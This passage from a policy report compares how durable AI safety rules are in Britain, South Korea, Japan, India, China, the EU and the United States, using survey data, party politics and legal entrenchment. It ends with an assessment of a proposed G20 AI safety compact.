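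Still, AISI has lasted surprisingly well since Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it in 2023. It has survived a change of governing party and another change of prime minister, and Burnham praised Sunak for creating it. The committee that found the ten gaps has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. British parties could still divide over AI, as they already do over taxing it. YouGov found in May 2026 that 55–58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservative and 34% of Reform UK voters. But a tax raises older arguments about business and redistribution that safety tests don't necessarily raise.

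If Britain passes an AI safety law, it will be easier to repeal than an American or European one. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it likes, and the House of Lords can do little more than delay it. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a law passed after the G20 summit of November 2027 would have less than two years to gain defenders before a new government could repeal it.

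### South Korea and Japan: laws that cost companies little

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending. It also sets safety requirements for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

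The Act is a good example of a law protected by agreement between parties. The National Assembly passed it by 260 votes out of 264, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The following June, voters elected Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party. Lee's government could have tried to scrap the law before it took effect, and his party had the seats to do it, but the party had voted for the law too.

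Companies also had little reason to fight the Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act supports the AI industry as well as regulating it, with measures on data centres, training data and help for small firms, so a developer that lobbied for repeal might lose more than it gained. The ministry that promotes the industry also enforces the Act, which makes lenient enforcement a bigger danger than repeal.

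Japan has gone further in the same direction. People there reported some of the lowest levels of fear of AI in Dong and colleagues' 20-country study, and parliament passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025 that contains no fines. The act asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and give guidance. Penalties come from other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Repealing the act would bring companies almost no benefit, and a cabinet that wanted lighter regulation could give less guidance.

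Judging by how little they cost companies, these two laws may well outlast stricter ones, though neither has yet faced a government that wanted to remove it. This does not mean that low public concern makes safety rules durable. If South Korea raised its maximum fine a thousandfold, companies would have a reason to organise against the law, and a public that worries little might not stop them.

South Korea also offers a second case of outrage over a specific harm, with less doubt that the outrage changed the law. In August 2024, reports spread that Telegram chat groups were sharing sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers. By 26 September, the National Assembly had made it a crime even to possess or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison. The law changed within weeks although general concern about AI was low. As in the EU, no major industry opposed the change.

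Concern about AI is low in India, which has no dedicated AI law. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share among the 25 countries surveyed. In guidelines published that November, the government favoured relying on existing laws for now. People who trust the authorities to manage AI may see less need to constrain them by law. Pew also found that people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust their own country more to regulate it, so demand for rules may be strongest among people who distrust their government's ability to write them.

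### China: rules without elections

Since August 2023, companies in China that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules on what it produces. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued these rules with other government bodies.

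The rules can last without voters' support because they serve the state. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is a political problem for the leadership whether or not the public minds. Officials also have an interest in preventing fraud, mass unemployment or an accident that makes the government look incompetent. As long as the leadership wants to control what AI tells people, the rules that give it that control should last, probably longer than rules that only protect consumers.

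Industry can still influence Chinese regulators. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made providers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version, issued three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public in China. Officials were weighing control against the wish to compete with American companies, much as politicians do elsewhere, but no parliament had to vote on the rules.

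A policy that depends on the leadership can also end suddenly. China kept its "zero-Covid" restrictions for almost three years, then dropped most of them on 7 December 2022, less than two weeks after protests spread to several cities. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus had become harder to contain and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. Public opinion can evidently matter in China, though it may take a crisis to show it. An AI rule could be dropped just as suddenly if the leadership decided it was holding the country back.

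Surveys provide little evidence of how much public support China's AI rules have. Support for regulation was higher in China than in the six other countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, but Chinese respondents who agree that AI requires regulation are also agreeing with their government. They may be hiding doubts, as list experiments on support for the Communist Party suggest. Or they may sincerely follow the official line, in which case their support would fade if the line changed. If support for a rule dropped as soon as the government relaxed it, public opinion probably wasn't keeping the rule in place.

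### How the places compare

Italicized entries in the table are inferences, and the others are based on surveys, votes or the text of laws. Unless otherwise noted, the concern figures are the percentages of people in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Place | Concern | Trust in the regulator | Party division | Legal entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | About half in Italy and Greece (2025), lower in many other members | Median of 54% in nine members trust the EU | Supporters of right-wing populist parties trust the EU less | *Strong against repeal, weak against delay* |
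| Britain | About 40% (2025) | 84% worry that government puts the technology sector first | Split on an AI tax, *small on safety* | No dedicated law |
| South Korea | 16% (2025) | *Unclear* | 260 of 264 members voted for the law | *Fairly strong, because the law costs companies little* |
| Japan | Low average fear in a 20-country study | *Unclear* | *Small* | *Fairly strong, for the same reason* |
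| China | No comparable figure | *Probably high, but surveys may exaggerate it* | No competing parties | *Strong while the leadership wants the rules* |
| India | 19% (2025) | 89% | *Unclear* | No dedicated law |
| United States | 52% (2026) | 44% (2025) | 18-point gap in trust, small gap on mandatory testing | State laws only, *exposed to federal override* |

Most of the data are in the columns on opinion. The last column relies more on inference because most of these laws are too new to have faced a serious attempt at repeal. The strongest evidence on entrenchment comes from the EU's postponement and South Korea's change of government.

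### What this means for international agreements

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes all seven places in the table, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. Governments can sign it even if their voters aren't equally worried. Britain might sign because its experts are alarmed, China because it wants control over AI, and India because it wants access to other countries' expertise. An agreement that relied on public fear of extinction would have much less public support in South Korea or India than one that also covered fraud, cyber-attacks and jobs.

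Governments may find it harder to agree on who does the checking. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% of people across the countries surveyed trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries that develop the most advanced models. The EU would still have trouble being seen as neutral, because populist-right voters in Europe trust it less than other Europeans do and its companies compete with American and Chinese ones. Governments would probably find joint inspections or an independent technical body easier to defend to their own voters.

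Voters outside the United States also seem willing to regulate American companies against Washington's wishes. English and colleagues asked people whether to enforce rules on big technology companies even at the risk of annoying President Trump. Britons favoured enforcement by 75% to 9%, Germans by 64% to 11% and Romanians by 43% to 29%. Some respondents may have been judging Trump more than regulation, and the question did not include a consequence such as a tariff.

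An agreement lasts only as long as its least committed important member stays in it. Suppose it needs five governments, and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would remain after five years would be 28% (0.95²⁵). In practice, their decisions would affect each other. If one government left, companies in other countries would have a strong argument for their own governments to leave too, but the prospect of a collapse might persuade a doubtful government to stay.

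How a government joins an agreement therefore affects how easily a later government can abandon it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, because each president could decide without the Senate. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be harder to abandon, but that approval would be very hard to get. In Britain, a prime minister could sign a political declaration without any vote, and the next one could ignore it just as easily. Writing the commitments into domestic law would make them harder to abandon in both countries.

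Burnham's plan to seek international agreement before legislating is therefore risky, because Britain would have no law until the slowest G20 government agreed. The argument for the plan is that most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. But Britain could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model there, and would then have more than principles to offer other governments. The Commons committee recommends both new domestic laws and an international convention.

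The EU's experience also suggests finishing the technical work early. The EU set a firm date for its high-risk duties but had not finished the standards, which gave opponents a respectable reason for delay. AISI has said it will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If governments haven't agreed on how to test a model by the compact's first deadline, they will have the same excuse for delay.
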